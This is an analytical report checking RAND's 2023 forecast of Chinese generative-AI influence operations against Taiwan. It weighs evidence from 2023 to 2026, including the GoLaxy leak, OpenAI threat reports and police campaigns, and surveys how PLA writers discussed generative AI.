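RAND's 2023 paper lists seven tactics that China had used against Taiwan, with an estimate of how generative AI would change each one. This list is the most concrete part of the forecast, but it gives no dates or quantities. The third column below rewords each estimate so that someone could check it. In every row, the actor is an organisation that investigators have linked to the Chinese state and the audience is Taiwanese. The deadline is 30 September 2025, two years after publication, which is a generous reading of "months rather than years".

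| Tactic | RAND's estimate | Version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising (paying influencers or others to promote a message) | May diminish, because China could make its own viral content | Investigators report fewer paid Taiwanese influencers than in the two years before the forecast |
| Bots for astroturfing | Likely to increase dramatically, with posts that read almost like human writing | Investigators find at least twice as many fake accounts as in the two years before, including a network of at least 100 whose posts a model wrote |
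| Cheapfakes (simple edits, or real images in a false context) | May diminish as realistic fakes become cheaper | Taiwanese fact-checkers record more AI-made images and videos than cheapfakes |
| Impersonation | Now possible to imitate a person's writing or appearance in bulk, without coercing that person | A campaign uses AI-made text, images or video of a named Taiwanese public figure |
| Keyword squatting (flooding search results for a term) | Works as before, but AI automates the content | A network floods a search term or hashtag with varied AI-written posts |
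| Swarming (filling a comment section or discussion) | AI automates large numbers of unique comments | A network posts AI-written comments on Taiwanese pages or forums |
| Testimonials (personal stories that sway readers) | AI can write them in bulk for many kinds of people | A campaign publishes AI-written stories by invented people |

RAND calls an outcome likely only in the row on astroturfing. In two rows it writes that a tactic "may diminish", which no outcome could contradict. The other four, on impersonation, keyword squatting, swarming and testimonials, describe what the technology can do, and most of those descriptions were already true when RAND published them. They become forecasts only if someone adds that China will use the capability. RAND also assumes in all seven rows that China adopts generative AI successfully. If it did not, the forecast that tactics would change would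 not have been tested.

RAND based the table on a Harvard catalogue of manipulation tactics and a study of Taiwan's 2020 elections, neither of which is a Chinese military text. The table therefore tests RAND's understanding of the technology and of earlier campaigns, and even if all its predictions came true, that would be little evidence of the value of reading Li. The predictions are also about "the PRC" as a whole, so the one on astroturfing could come true without any involvement by the PLA. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reprinted the table unchanged in his February 2024 testimony, 19 days after Taiwan's presidential election, when he could have begun checking its predictions.

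Six of the rows depend on someone showing that AI made the material, which is usually text. Marcellino and colleagues expected this to be difficult, noting that people could defeat even OpenAI's own detection tool by asking ChatGPT to vary its choice of words. Good evidence is more likely to come from a leak, or from an AI company that can see what its users asked for, than from the posts themselves. The advertising row is easier to check because payments leave records, but fewer known payments might only mean that the payers had become more careful.

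RAND also suggested a warning sign closer to Li's research. Marcellino and colleagues wrote that China's development of language models focused on Taiwanese text, for instance from the bulletin board PTT, would be a specific indicator of its intent. Unlike the seven tactics, this sign concerns an input to a campaign, so an analyst could look for it in papers and purchasing records before any campaign began. The sign is imperfect because a company might train such a model for translation or for customers in Taiwan.

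A forecast drawn from Li's papers would have focused on how an influence operation is organised. Investigators who obtained a Chinese operation's internal records could look for orders that set the tone and style of posts, accounts with fixed ages and occupations, posting times that change with the public's reaction, and rehearsals on a simulated audience. None of RAND's seven rows covers these features, which would distinguish Li's design from the general expectation that propagandists will use chatbots to write faster.

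### What one career can show

Li's papers show how one line of work developed, which a researcher would miss by sampling many authors at one moment each. He moved from predicting opinion to designing systems for changing it, and then to the text generator itself. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use, Li was still improving one component. He and a co-author named Gong published research that month on making generated text express emotion more convincingly. They used a version of BERT, a language model that Google had released years earlier, and Marcellino and colleagues placed the work in their second generation.

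This long record makes it unlikely that Li was just following a trend. His 2016 paper came six years before ChatGPT, and he kept working on the same problem after changing jobs. An analyst who read only a single 2023 article on AI personas could not tell how long its author had worked on the subject.

In 2019 Li wrote that posts were mechanical. According to Yang, RAND found that he was still writing in 2023 that online posting was inefficient and relied on human labour. If he knew what the PLA's operators were using, his second complaint suggests that nobody had put a system like his into service in those four years. He may not have known about secret work, and academics have a reason to describe a problem as unsolved, since it justifies their next paper. Even so, his complaints are better evidence about adoption than the designs are, and they point towards delay.

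Co-authors and grants reveal connections that an article's text does not. Li's link to Base 311 through a co-author means that at least one person in a unit that runs propaganda had seen the idea and put their name to it. The link would be stronger if Li and the co-author had worked together repeatedly, or if the co-author had held a command. One shared paper may also come from an old friendship or a student's posting.

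RAND's later study of Li's career can add only limited support to the forecast because of the order in which RAND read his papers. Marcellino and colleagues cited four of them in 2023, and a team that included three of the same people later read more than 220. The larger collection could have led them to abandon the forecast, and it did not. But they had already chosen Li because his model, in their words, "matches the threat we have outlined above", so they would find a resemblance to that threat in his other papers too.

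### How far Li can stand for the PLA

Finding one striking author in a large group of researchers is almost no evidence that the PLA has a plan to build AI personas. Suppose that 200 PLA researchers write about influencing opinion, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of publishing a full design for AI personas even if no such plan exists. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If a real plan raised each researcher's chance to 5 per cent, at least one such design would be almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.02.

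Counting the designs would help more, but it requires looking at the whole group of authors. With the same invented numbers, an analyst who read all 200 authors would expect to find four designs if there were no plan and ten if there were. Finding exactly ten would be about 26 times as likely with a plan as without one. The true ratio would be lower, because the authors do not write independently of each other.

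One chapter of the study by Smith and colleagues discusses Li alongside other Chinese writers, including some who called for going on the offensive, some who still feared social media, and some at the Foreign Ministry who were interested in the subject. The chapter shows that Li was not alone, but not how common his view was, because the researchers looked for comparable authors instead of sampling at random.

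The idea RAND feared most did not come only from Li. In 2018 two writers from Huayi, the broadcaster linked to Base 311, recommended joining existing Facebook communities, taking part in harmless conversation, and introducing politics later. Marcellino and colleagues think the article was probably meant as a guide for operators. Its advice resembles the patient AI personas in RAND's opening example more than Li's block diagram does, and its writers worked closer to operations than Li did. If RAND had built its case on this article instead, it would have had less to say about technology and more about how a campaign might behave.

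Li's papers are good evidence that PLA-linked engineers understood the problem and had a plausible design. To show that the PLA shared his aims, an analyst would need evidence from outside his work, such as a PLA request to buy a similar system, an official text that adopted his terms, or papers from operational units that described using one. The company GoLaxy has since provided a hint of this kind. In a document apparently written soon after Hong Kong's 2020 security law, which it treats as recent, GoLaxy claimed that front-line units of the Strategic Support Force, the Ministry of State Security and others were using parts of its system for analysing and guiding opinion. GoLaxy has reason to exaggerate its customers' interest. If the claim is true, RAND was right that the PLA wanted such software, but the PLA was already getting some of it from a company while RAND's researchers were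 studying Li's papers.

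## Chinese operations from 2023 to 2026, checked against the forecast

In September 2023, RAND researchers warned that generative AI could soon let Chinese propagandists run large networks of convincing fake people. Technology companies, researchers, journalists and Taiwanese officials have since published enough about Chinese operations to check much of that forecast, but each had a limited view. Social media platforms can examine only the accounts on their own service, AI companies can see only what their own users typed, and leaked documents show what one organisation wrote about itself. Most of these observers would have missed an operation that ran a Chinese model on its own computers and leaked nothing.

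### AI images, voices and presenters

Microsoft's threat analysts reported in September 2023 that some suspected Chinese accounts on Western social media had been posting AI-made images since about March. In his 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga quoted their finding that real users engaged more with these images, but he thought the activity was probably small-scale experimentation.

In December 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, described a more ambitious network, which it named Shadow Play. Its YouTube channels published English-language video essays that favoured China and criticised the United States. ASPI found that the operators had used AI to make thumbnails and probably voice-overs, and that the network had attracted "an unusually large audience". AI voices help organisations with few fluent English speakers, a shortage that PLA researchers complain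 of. They are just as useful to a company that makes cheap videos, and the channels' shared political line does not show who paid for them.

Two days before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, the *Taipei Times* reported officials' claims that China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, was producing videos against President Tsai Ing-wen with AI-generated voices and fake presenters. The videos reportedly attracted little attention. The claims came from the government under attack, and they concerned an intelligence agency, not the PLA. Marcellino and colleagues had already placed synthetic presenters in their second generation of manipulation, so the videos do not show that China had reached the third.

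### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of Chinese files. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says he pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist. The files came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The New York Times* reported on them on 5 August 2025, and Goldstein and Benson have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy denied the allegations.

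The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises a later, closer reading of the documents by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. The documents include a pitch, apparently to the Academy's leaders, for a product called the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System. GoLaxy wrote that the system could follow daily political events, pick out influential people, write text in several styles, and publish it through hundreds of humanlike accounts that staff controlled from one dashboard. As evidence of its ability, the company claimed to have sorted through 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users around the time of the territory's national security law and identified about 3,000 key people.

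GoLaxy's database on Taiwan held profiles of 170 politicians, records of 75 parties and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant. A weekly report from late 2023, about six weeks before the presidential election, covered 634,448 items of online content. In another project, GoLaxy planned to build at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English in ten scripted situations. These plans resemble RAND's forecast more closely than anything else made public.

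The documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it was doing. The Record reported, based on the files, that the personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States, but Doublethink Lab's researchers could identify only four accounts they were confident GoLaxy ran. Two of these stood out because GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the files, had followed or befriended them. The accounts were at an early stage and did not seem to be part of a sophisticated campaign. The researchers may have missed other accounts, but GoLaxy admitted that creating believable accounts in bulk without alerting the platforms was a bottleneck. It responded with detailed rules for staff, such as giving each person one device and one cluster of accounts.

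Press accounts disagree about how many members of Congress GoLaxy profiled. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reported profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers, and The Record reported at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The Online Citizen describes a template with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023. Both versions could be true, but an early reader of the files may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. If so, GoLaxy covered more than four times as many legislators as first reported, but its list was over two years old when the files surfaced and looks more like a directory than a set of chosen targets.

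GoLaxy's client list matters most for a forecast based on PLA journals. It includes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, and Unit 61716, which is Base 311. Base 311's staff wrote about Taiwanese social media, and one of its researchers wrote a paper with Li Bicheng. If the list is accurate, the unit was also buying from a company that was planning AI personas. The list does not show what Base 311 bought, which may have been only software for monitoring Taiwanese opinion.

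### The commercial public-opinion industry

GoLaxy is part of a large industry of Chinese firms that sell "public sentiment" services, which *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) studied using company websites, procurement records and the leaked files. Officials' careers can suffer when their departments lose control of online criticism, so they pay companies to spot it early. By 2009, GoLaxy was selling a monitoring system and had used the 2008 milk powder scandal to advertise it. In 2016, a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents. Police bureaus, universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices became regular buyers.

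Many of these firms also sell software for managing online commentators, who post on the authorities' behalf. One product, Army Dog, lets administrators assign tasks, distribute talking points and track what each person has posted. Ohlberg found that these systems still depended heavily on human operators and that fully autonomous ones seemed to be mostly in testing. Sellers were adding language models such as DeepSeek's R1, which are most useful for operations abroad because few staff have good foreign-language skills.

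Chinese citizens and emigrants use Western platforms, so officials in China also worry about criticism there. According to Ohlberg, even authorities in small cities with little international exposure now want suppliers that can cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. A forecaster who read only military journals would have had no reason to think of local authorities as buyers.

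### The police and their "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user repeatedly asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert campaigns against critics of the Party at home and abroad. This let OpenAI's investigators read an operator's internal reporting, which outsiders seldom see.

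According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user also wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models from China that anyone can run on their own computers, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation, content and paperwork. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments, and people tend to exaggerate when reporting to their superiors.

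OpenAI's investigators could check one campaign against public posts. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The investigators found a hashtag from the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, often on accounts created that October. Unconnected people are unlikely to have coined such an odd phrase in the same weeks, so the user almost certainly had inside knowledge of the campaign.

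The search also showed that the campaign had done poorly. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular picture on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The hashtag was in slightly unnatural Japanese, and a more idiomatic version appeared only in November. Language models are good at avoiding such errors, so the operators either did not use one for this task or did not check its work. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the campaign probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's report supports only the narrower conclusion that the user's province had tried such models and that the campaign did not use ChatGPT.

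Much of the effort aimed to silence people instead of persuading them. The user described more than 100 tactics, including provoking dissidents into angry replies and then reporting them to the platform, copying their accounts so that searches led to the fakes, and spreading a false obituary. OpenAI found traces matching several of these tactics. A website that published dissidents' personal information had the same name the user gave it, and OpenAI had linked that site in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network.

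### Two campaigns aimed at Americans

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two more groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and pictures that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Others posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including mothers, clerks and students, and encouraged a former Chinese police officer based there to speak about the failures of US policy. OpenAI thought this tactic was new.

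The company's staff also had ChatGPT polish a plan for Facebook. The plan was to build trustworthy personas through everyday and lifestyle posts, have the accounts support each other, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts. Staff asked for code to automate logins across several platforms, but people still wrote the prompts and managed the work.

In the other group, users asked for cartoons and comments about US tariffs, specifying that the cartoons show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also requested material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with the police, but OpenAI could not establish which organisation employed them. Most of the posts OpenAI traced to the two campaigns drew little or no engagement.

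OpenAI can link prompts to published posts with unusual confidence, so it has better evidence of AI authorship than platforms do. But it sees only operators who choose an American chatbot, and China's police seem to prefer local models. It also has a stake in the dispute over data centres, so its description of the campaign as an attack on American AI deserves more caution than its account of the posts.

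### Taiwan before the 2026 local elections

Reports from Taiwan in 2026 are more recent but less specific about AI. In June, Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reported a cybersecurity expert's warning that a coordinated Facebook campaign was probably a Chinese test run for the November elections. In October, the National Security Bureau told legislators that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information in nine months, up about 48 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). That total, about 9,000 a day, counts items rather than accounts or AI-made posts, and "disputed" leaves room for judgement.

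AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reported that Taiwanese officials gave Meta a list of nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts in November. Meta then removed thousands of accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. The removals support the officials' view that the accounts broke Meta's rules, but they do not show that an AI model wrote the posts or that a military unit ran the accounts.

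OpenAI's newest publication on influence operations, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dates from October 2026 and concerns Russia and Iran.

### The seven predictions

The table scores RAND's seven predictions about tactics against Taiwan on evidence up to the deadline of 30 September 2025. It also gives a more lenient score, which accepts any foreign audience and evidence up to December 2026. A verdict of "not" means none of the reports described above contains the required evidence.

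| RAND's prediction | Taiwan, by September 2025 | Any foreign audience, by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: fewer paid influencers | Undecidable | Undecidable | No count of payments. Police claimed to have sought help from Japanese influencers, and a contractor planned Facebook advertisements |
| Astroturfing: twice as many fake accounts, including an AI-written network of at least 100 | Undecidable | Partly | GoLaxy described hundreds of accounts, but researchers found four. Police used thousands, with an unknown share of AI-written posts |
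| Cheapfakes: AI-made fakes outnumber simple ones | Undecidable | Undecidable | No tally. The campaign against Takaichi used both |
| Impersonation: AI-made material depicting a named Taiwanese figure | Partly | Partly | The 2024 videos attacked Tsai but used invented presenters. Police copied dissidents' accounts, with no reported use of AI |
| Keyword squatting: varied AI-written posts flood a search term | Not | Partly | A contractor's AI-written posts used hashtags about data centres, in small numbers |
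| Swarming: a network posts AI-written comments | Undecidable | Borne out, on a small scale | GoLaxy claimed to automate comments. Fake accounts on X posted comments that ChatGPT had written |
| Testimonials: AI-written stories by invented people | Not | Partly | A contractor's staff posed as immigrants, but mostly to encourage an influencer |

No prediction clearly came true by the strict standard. Four cannot be decided, mainly because outsiders cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the posts, or how many accounts there were before. Marcellino and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty.

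Under the lenient standard, RAND has one success and four partial successes, but that standard is much easier to meet. It adds more than a year and every country outside China, so a single AI-written campaign anywhere could satisfy several rows. RAND called only its astroturfing forecast likely. It predicted a dramatic increase, and the evidence for that remains weak. Police staff may have used more AI than they reported, or they may have described a few trials as a programme.

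RAND's list also omits the methods the police favour, such as false complaints to platforms and threats against relatives. RAND drew the list from Harvard's catalogue of manipulation, which mostly covers ways of spreading messages. A Chinese operation meant to stop critics from posting could succeed without using any of the seven tactics.

### Speed, volume, autonomy and audience

RAND's scenario, in which threats would emerge within months, came true for AI-generated pictures and voices, both in use by the end of 2023. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) described China-linked accounts as increasingly using generative AI to produce content and refine operations. But the scenario also included systems that ran a whole campaign, and more than three years later investigators have published no example of such a system.

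Taiwan's figures suggest that China is spreading more disputed material, which fits RAND's forecast of greater volume, but they do not show that AI caused the increase. RAND had also expected AI to replace most of the human labour, but the police reports describe 300 staff in one province and teams in others. AI may have made each worker more productive, but the operations still needed them.

The forecast on autonomy has not come true so far. The firms Ohlberg described were still selling tools for supervising people. The operators OpenAI observed typed requests for batches of comments, read the results and posted them through accounts that other software or colleagues maintained. GoLaxy had the most autonomous design, but it was short of money and accounts. Acquiring fake accounts was one of its main hurdles, especially on Facebook, although Marcellino and colleagues had written that this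 "has historically not been a great hurdle".

RAND had also expected AI to make networks harder to detect. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI's investigators worked from a rare hashtag, shared images and account creation dates, none of which varied wording would have hidden. But better-hidden networks may have gone unnoticed.

RAND's researchers had their highest expectations for reach. They thought AI might dramatically increase a campaign's effect, but warned that believable content would not necessarily influence anyone. The warning has proved more accurate. In one update the police user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI compared several operations and found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none.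 It concluded that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI.

Shadow Play is the main exception, and may be an important one, because it offered complete videos instead of comments from unknown accounts. Engagement is also a poor measure of harassment, since a message can drive a dissident offline even if nobody else reads it. The police user claimed that some targets had lost followers or given up. Experts in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) make the related point that disinformation in Taiwan can erode trust in democracy even if it does not change votes.

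### Who acted, and whether the PLA is better hidden

Most of the Chinese organisations that observers connected to AI-assisted influence work between 2023 and 2026 were police bodies and companies. Taiwanese officials also named the Ministry of State Security. No public report identifies a PLA unit as the operator of an AI-assisted campaign. RAND had chosen the PLA as an illustration and said that other parts of the Party-state were involved, so the forecast about China does not fail on this point. But Li's papers were supposed to be informative about the PLA in particular, and less has come to light about the PLA than about the other organisations.

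The PLA's operations may be better hidden. According to Ohlberg, military and intelligence units, unlike local governments, typically do not publish detailed purchasing records. Police operators exposed themselves by pasting internal reports into an American chatbot, which a disciplined military unit with its own models would not do. The PLA might also be saving its tools for a war over Taiwan.

This explanation is plausible, but it can account for any absence of evidence. The invented figures used earlier were a 60 per cent chance that a PLA unit runs AI personas and a one-in-three chance that a published report would then name it. With those figures, three years without such a report would lower the 60 per cent to 50. If the chance of exposure were only one in ten, the estimate would still fall, to about 57. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence against PLA involvement, not a reason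 to become more confident of it.

GoLaxy's client list suggests that the PLA and companies are partly overlapping actors. A military unit can buy monitoring, accounts or text from a supplier, and investigators who trace the posts will find the supplier. The recordings about Taiwan's 2018 elections, if genuine, describe the same arrangement. Doublethink Lab concluded that Chinese influence operations rely on commercial technology companies as well as military and intelligence agencies. One company's files are bound to make companies look important, but OpenAI's evidence about a contractor and Ohlberg's procurement records support the same conclusion from different sources.

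Police involvement was also easier to foresee than RAND's choice of example implies. In April 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, and in August Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Both came before RAND published its report, although RAND last updated the text before Meta's finding. A forecaster going by which Chinese organisation had most recently been caught would have named the police.

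### Compared with a forecast from technology and cost

In January 2023, a month before RAND's first draft, Goldstein (not the Vanderbilt researcher), Sastry and others published a forecast based on the technology and its cost. As Marcellino and colleagues summarise it, generative AI would make influence operations cheaper, more plausible and harder to detect, attract more actors, and perhaps inspire new tactics. The forecast is a good baseline because it doesn't draw on Li Bicheng's work.

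| Baseline forecast | What happened in the Chinese cases |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | Plausible, but no published budget shows a saving |
| More actors | Consistent with a contractor for provincial governments and small-city buyers, although the industry is older than generative AI |
| More plausible content | Mixed. Shadow Play found an audience, but the first Takaichi hashtag was clumsy |
| Harder detection | Undecidable, because only detected networks are visible |
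| New tactics | Borne out, if OpenAI is right that inventing immigrants to encourage an influencer was new |

RAND's forecast did no better than the baseline on these general points because it made the same claims. It added that China would be among the users, that the PLA wanted the technology, and that operators would build systems like Li's. China's use was foreseeable without military journals. Whether the PLA has used the technology remains unresolved.

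The features that set Li's design apart give a more specific test of the forecast. OpenAI's contractor used personas with occupations, and the people who made the tariff cartoons had rules about what to show. GoLaxy proposed simulating the preferences and language of target audiences to build personas, not to rehearse a campaign. Nothing published shows posting times that adapt to public opinion. The matches are not very informative, since advertising agencies also invent typical customers and give writers a brief.

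The 2018 Huayi article was a better forecast. It advised starting with harmless conversation on Facebook and introducing politics later. The contractor's 2026 Facebook plan recommends much the same, and the pet and travel pages that Taiwanese groups exposed after the November elections worked the same way. A forecast based on technology and cost would not have included this tactic. It has limited value as a warning, though, because ordinary marketers also build an audience before selling anything and the method works without AI.

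The journals also explained why Chinese operators would want help with languages, and later evidence supports their explanation. Police staff used AI for translation, the June accounts requested text in at least four languages, and Ohlberg found the same shortage of skilled staff across the industry. But someone who had not read the journals could have guessed in 2023 that an organisation working in many foreign languages would use AI to write in them.

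A forecaster would have learned more about who was likely to act from company websites and procurement notices. Anyone who read Chinese could consult them, and they described products with named buyers. GoLaxy had sold opinion monitoring since 2009 and had publicly listed security and military bodies as clients. The part of its website about government relationships stayed up until the summer of 2025, when Goldstein saw it disappear while he and Benson were preparing to publish.

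## What PLA writers said about generative AI, counted and translated

RAND based its 2023 forecast largely on the papers of one researcher, Li Bicheng. By the time the forecast appeared, ChatGPT had prompted many articles by other PLA authors, and several analysts have since read such articles in bulk. Reading many authors reduces the risk of mistaking one researcher's enthusiasm for the view of the whole PLA, but the results depend on which journals the analysts read, which Chinese words they searched for and, for readers who don't know Chinese, the translation.

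### The first articles and the first survey

*PLA Daily* opened the public discussion in early 2023 with an analysis of how the armed forces might use ChatGPT. Zhang Tong reported in *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT* that the analysis covered information gathering, cognitive warfare and AI's general weaknesses, and suggested that human innovation could provide an edge over the technology. In May 2023, Irene Zhang explained in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* that the Chinese public rarely reads the military press but that PLA members use it for training and education. Many of these articles are therefore lessons for officers. They show what officers are expected to think about, which may differ from what any headquarters is planning.

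In August 2023 Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute surveyed the early writings. He sorted the proposed uses into seven areas, including decision-making, logistics, training and the cognitive domain, and recorded the writers' reservations as well as their hopes. The Washington Times (2023) began its report on the survey by saying that China's military "is working on artificial intelligence weapons", and wrote that the PLA had "disclosed work" on systems like ChatGPT. Proposing uses for a technology shows only an interest in it. A year later the newspaper similarly exaggerated RAND's findings about Li.

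Other analysts have assembled larger or more systematic collections, though not all concern generative AI. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) studied how Chinese writers imagined "intelligent warfare", and CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined the obstacles those writers saw. Takagi (2025) read a year of *PLA Daily* for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, and RAND's Wang and colleagues focused on technical journals.

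| Study | Texts | Period the texts cover | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles | October 2017 to December 2020 | The concept of intelligent warfare |
| CSET | 59 journal articles | 2020 to 2022 | Obstacles to military AI |
| Takagi | About 370 articles, 132 of them on AI | January to December 2023 | All military theory in *PLA Daily* |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles | January 2024 to July 2025 | AI in weapons and logistics |

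Together these collections cover nearly eight years, but their totals don't establish a trend because each team chose its texts by a different rule. Only Takagi also counted articles on other subjects, so only Takagi's figures show what share of the discussion concerned AI.

### One year of *PLA Daily*

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, examined all the articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of about 370, 132 (36 per cent) dealt with intelligentization. These included 40 on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognitive domain operations and 10 on battlefield awareness. Cognitive domain operations featured in about 11 per cent of the articles on AI and under 4 per cent of the total.

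These figures are good evidence of attention, partly because *PLA Daily* typically prints only four theory articles every Tuesday and Thursday, so each article on AI takes the place of one on something else. The figures cannot show whether interest was rising, because Takagi did not count an earlier year. Officers had a reason to write about intelligentization in 2023 whatever they thought of ChatGPT, since Xi Jinping had mentioned it three times at the Party congress of October 2022. Small counts also vary by chance. If the same search for 2024 found a hypothetical 20 articles on cognitive domain operations, up from 14, the rise of six would be about one standard deviation, since √(14 + 20) ≈ 5.8. The true uncertainty would be larger because authors take up one another's topics.

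According to Takagi's summary of the 14 articles, the writers compared information to ammunition, which works best when it matches the target. They suggested analysing people's online data to tailor messages, as Western companies do for advertising. They thought language models would help to analyse public opinion and write disinformation based on the results. The summary mentions deepfakes but not networks of AI personas, which were central to RAND's forecast. A forecaster who had read only these articles would have expected opinion analysis and tailored content. Chinese police and contractors later used AI for such work, but a forecaster could have predicted the same uses from ordinary marketing practice.

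Takagi also does not separate what the writers recommend for the PLA from what they believe the United States does, so it is unclear whose methods some of the 14 articles describe. Gerasimov's readers missed the same distinction. Takagi then generalizes from individual writers to the PLA, concluding that it knows its reforms could rest on an overestimate of AI and intends to beat the US military by designing a new kind of war. The articles show that editors let writers voice such doubts and that many writers repeated the slogan about first-class armies designing wars, but not which systems the Central Military Commission paid for.

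CSET has defended reading officers' own articles by arguing that high-level plans are poor indicators of AI development and that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". The same criticism applies to the articles, since an officer loses little if nobody adopts the idea. Their advantage is that they describe problems in detail, including ones such as bad data that an official plan would probably leave out.

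### RAND's 16 journals

Wang and colleagues describe their sample as more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. Some are news reports and commentary, so the number of journal articles is smaller. Most of the journals are technical, such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. The researchers found their sources by snowballing, which means starting with a few sources and following them to others. They concluded that the vast majority of the PLA's AI research concerned weapons and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

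Wang and colleagues chose to study kill chains and logistics because earlier work had already covered influence operations, so their results are not evidence that the PLA had lost interest in influence. They acknowledge that the PLA has a considerable literature on propaganda and cognitive warfare. Their list of journals includes the *Journal of National University of Defense Technology* (国防科技大学学报) but not the similarly titled *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), where Li Bicheng and Base 311's researchers published. Wang and colleagues argue that their journals are representative because the themes match the PLA's stated goal of faster kill chains, but journals about missiles and control theory would match that goal whether or not they were representative.

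The sample also affects which topics seem to be missing. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI that escapes human control, and suggested these might be blind spots. But Takagi had found many *PLA Daily* articles in 2023 that warned of weapons going out of control, unintended first strikes, and crises that moved faster than politicians could decide. Opinion may have changed between the two periods, but a simpler explanation is that missile engineers have little reason to discuss crises in their papers. Wang and colleagues added that they could not tell why authors avoided these subjects, and that classified journals might cover them.

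Their comparison of journals with news reports is more useful to a forecaster. They found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of machines. The comparison separates ideas that units have adopted from ideas that writers only recommend. It would not work for covert propaganda, because no unit would announce that in the news. Wang and colleagues also leave open how often concepts from PLA journals reach deployment, and a forecaster would need that rate to turn a count of articles into a probability.

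### What the authors doubted

The writers Takagi studied objected that ChatGPT needs huge amounts of good data, cannot update itself in real time, and gives random answers about military matters that its training did not cover. They also worried that an enemy might contaminate the data. According to Recorded Future, some researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warned in February 2024 that the limits of such models could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. In June a team that included other academy researchers presented a military intelligence model built on Meta's Llama and claimed that it could support commanders. The team also wrote that current language models invent too much for direct use in open-source intelligence, so an analyst could quote the article as evidence of either enthusiasm or caution.

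Most of these doubts are about accuracy, which matters less in propaganda than in command. An officer needs a true answer when asking a model where the enemy is, but not when asking it to invent a thousand complaints about Taiwan's government. The doubts are therefore weak evidence that the PLA would hold back from using AI in influence operations.

A more relevant doubt is whether a model will keep to the Party's line. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, and thought PLA authors might take such reliability for granted. Police researchers did discuss the problem. Recorded Future cites a June 2024 article by researchers at the People's Public Security University, who feared that careless use of ChatGPT would weaken the Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work, because an American company had built it and trained it largely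 on English text. A search of only PLA journals would have missed this discussion, and police operators later ran some of the best-documented Chinese campaigns that used AI.

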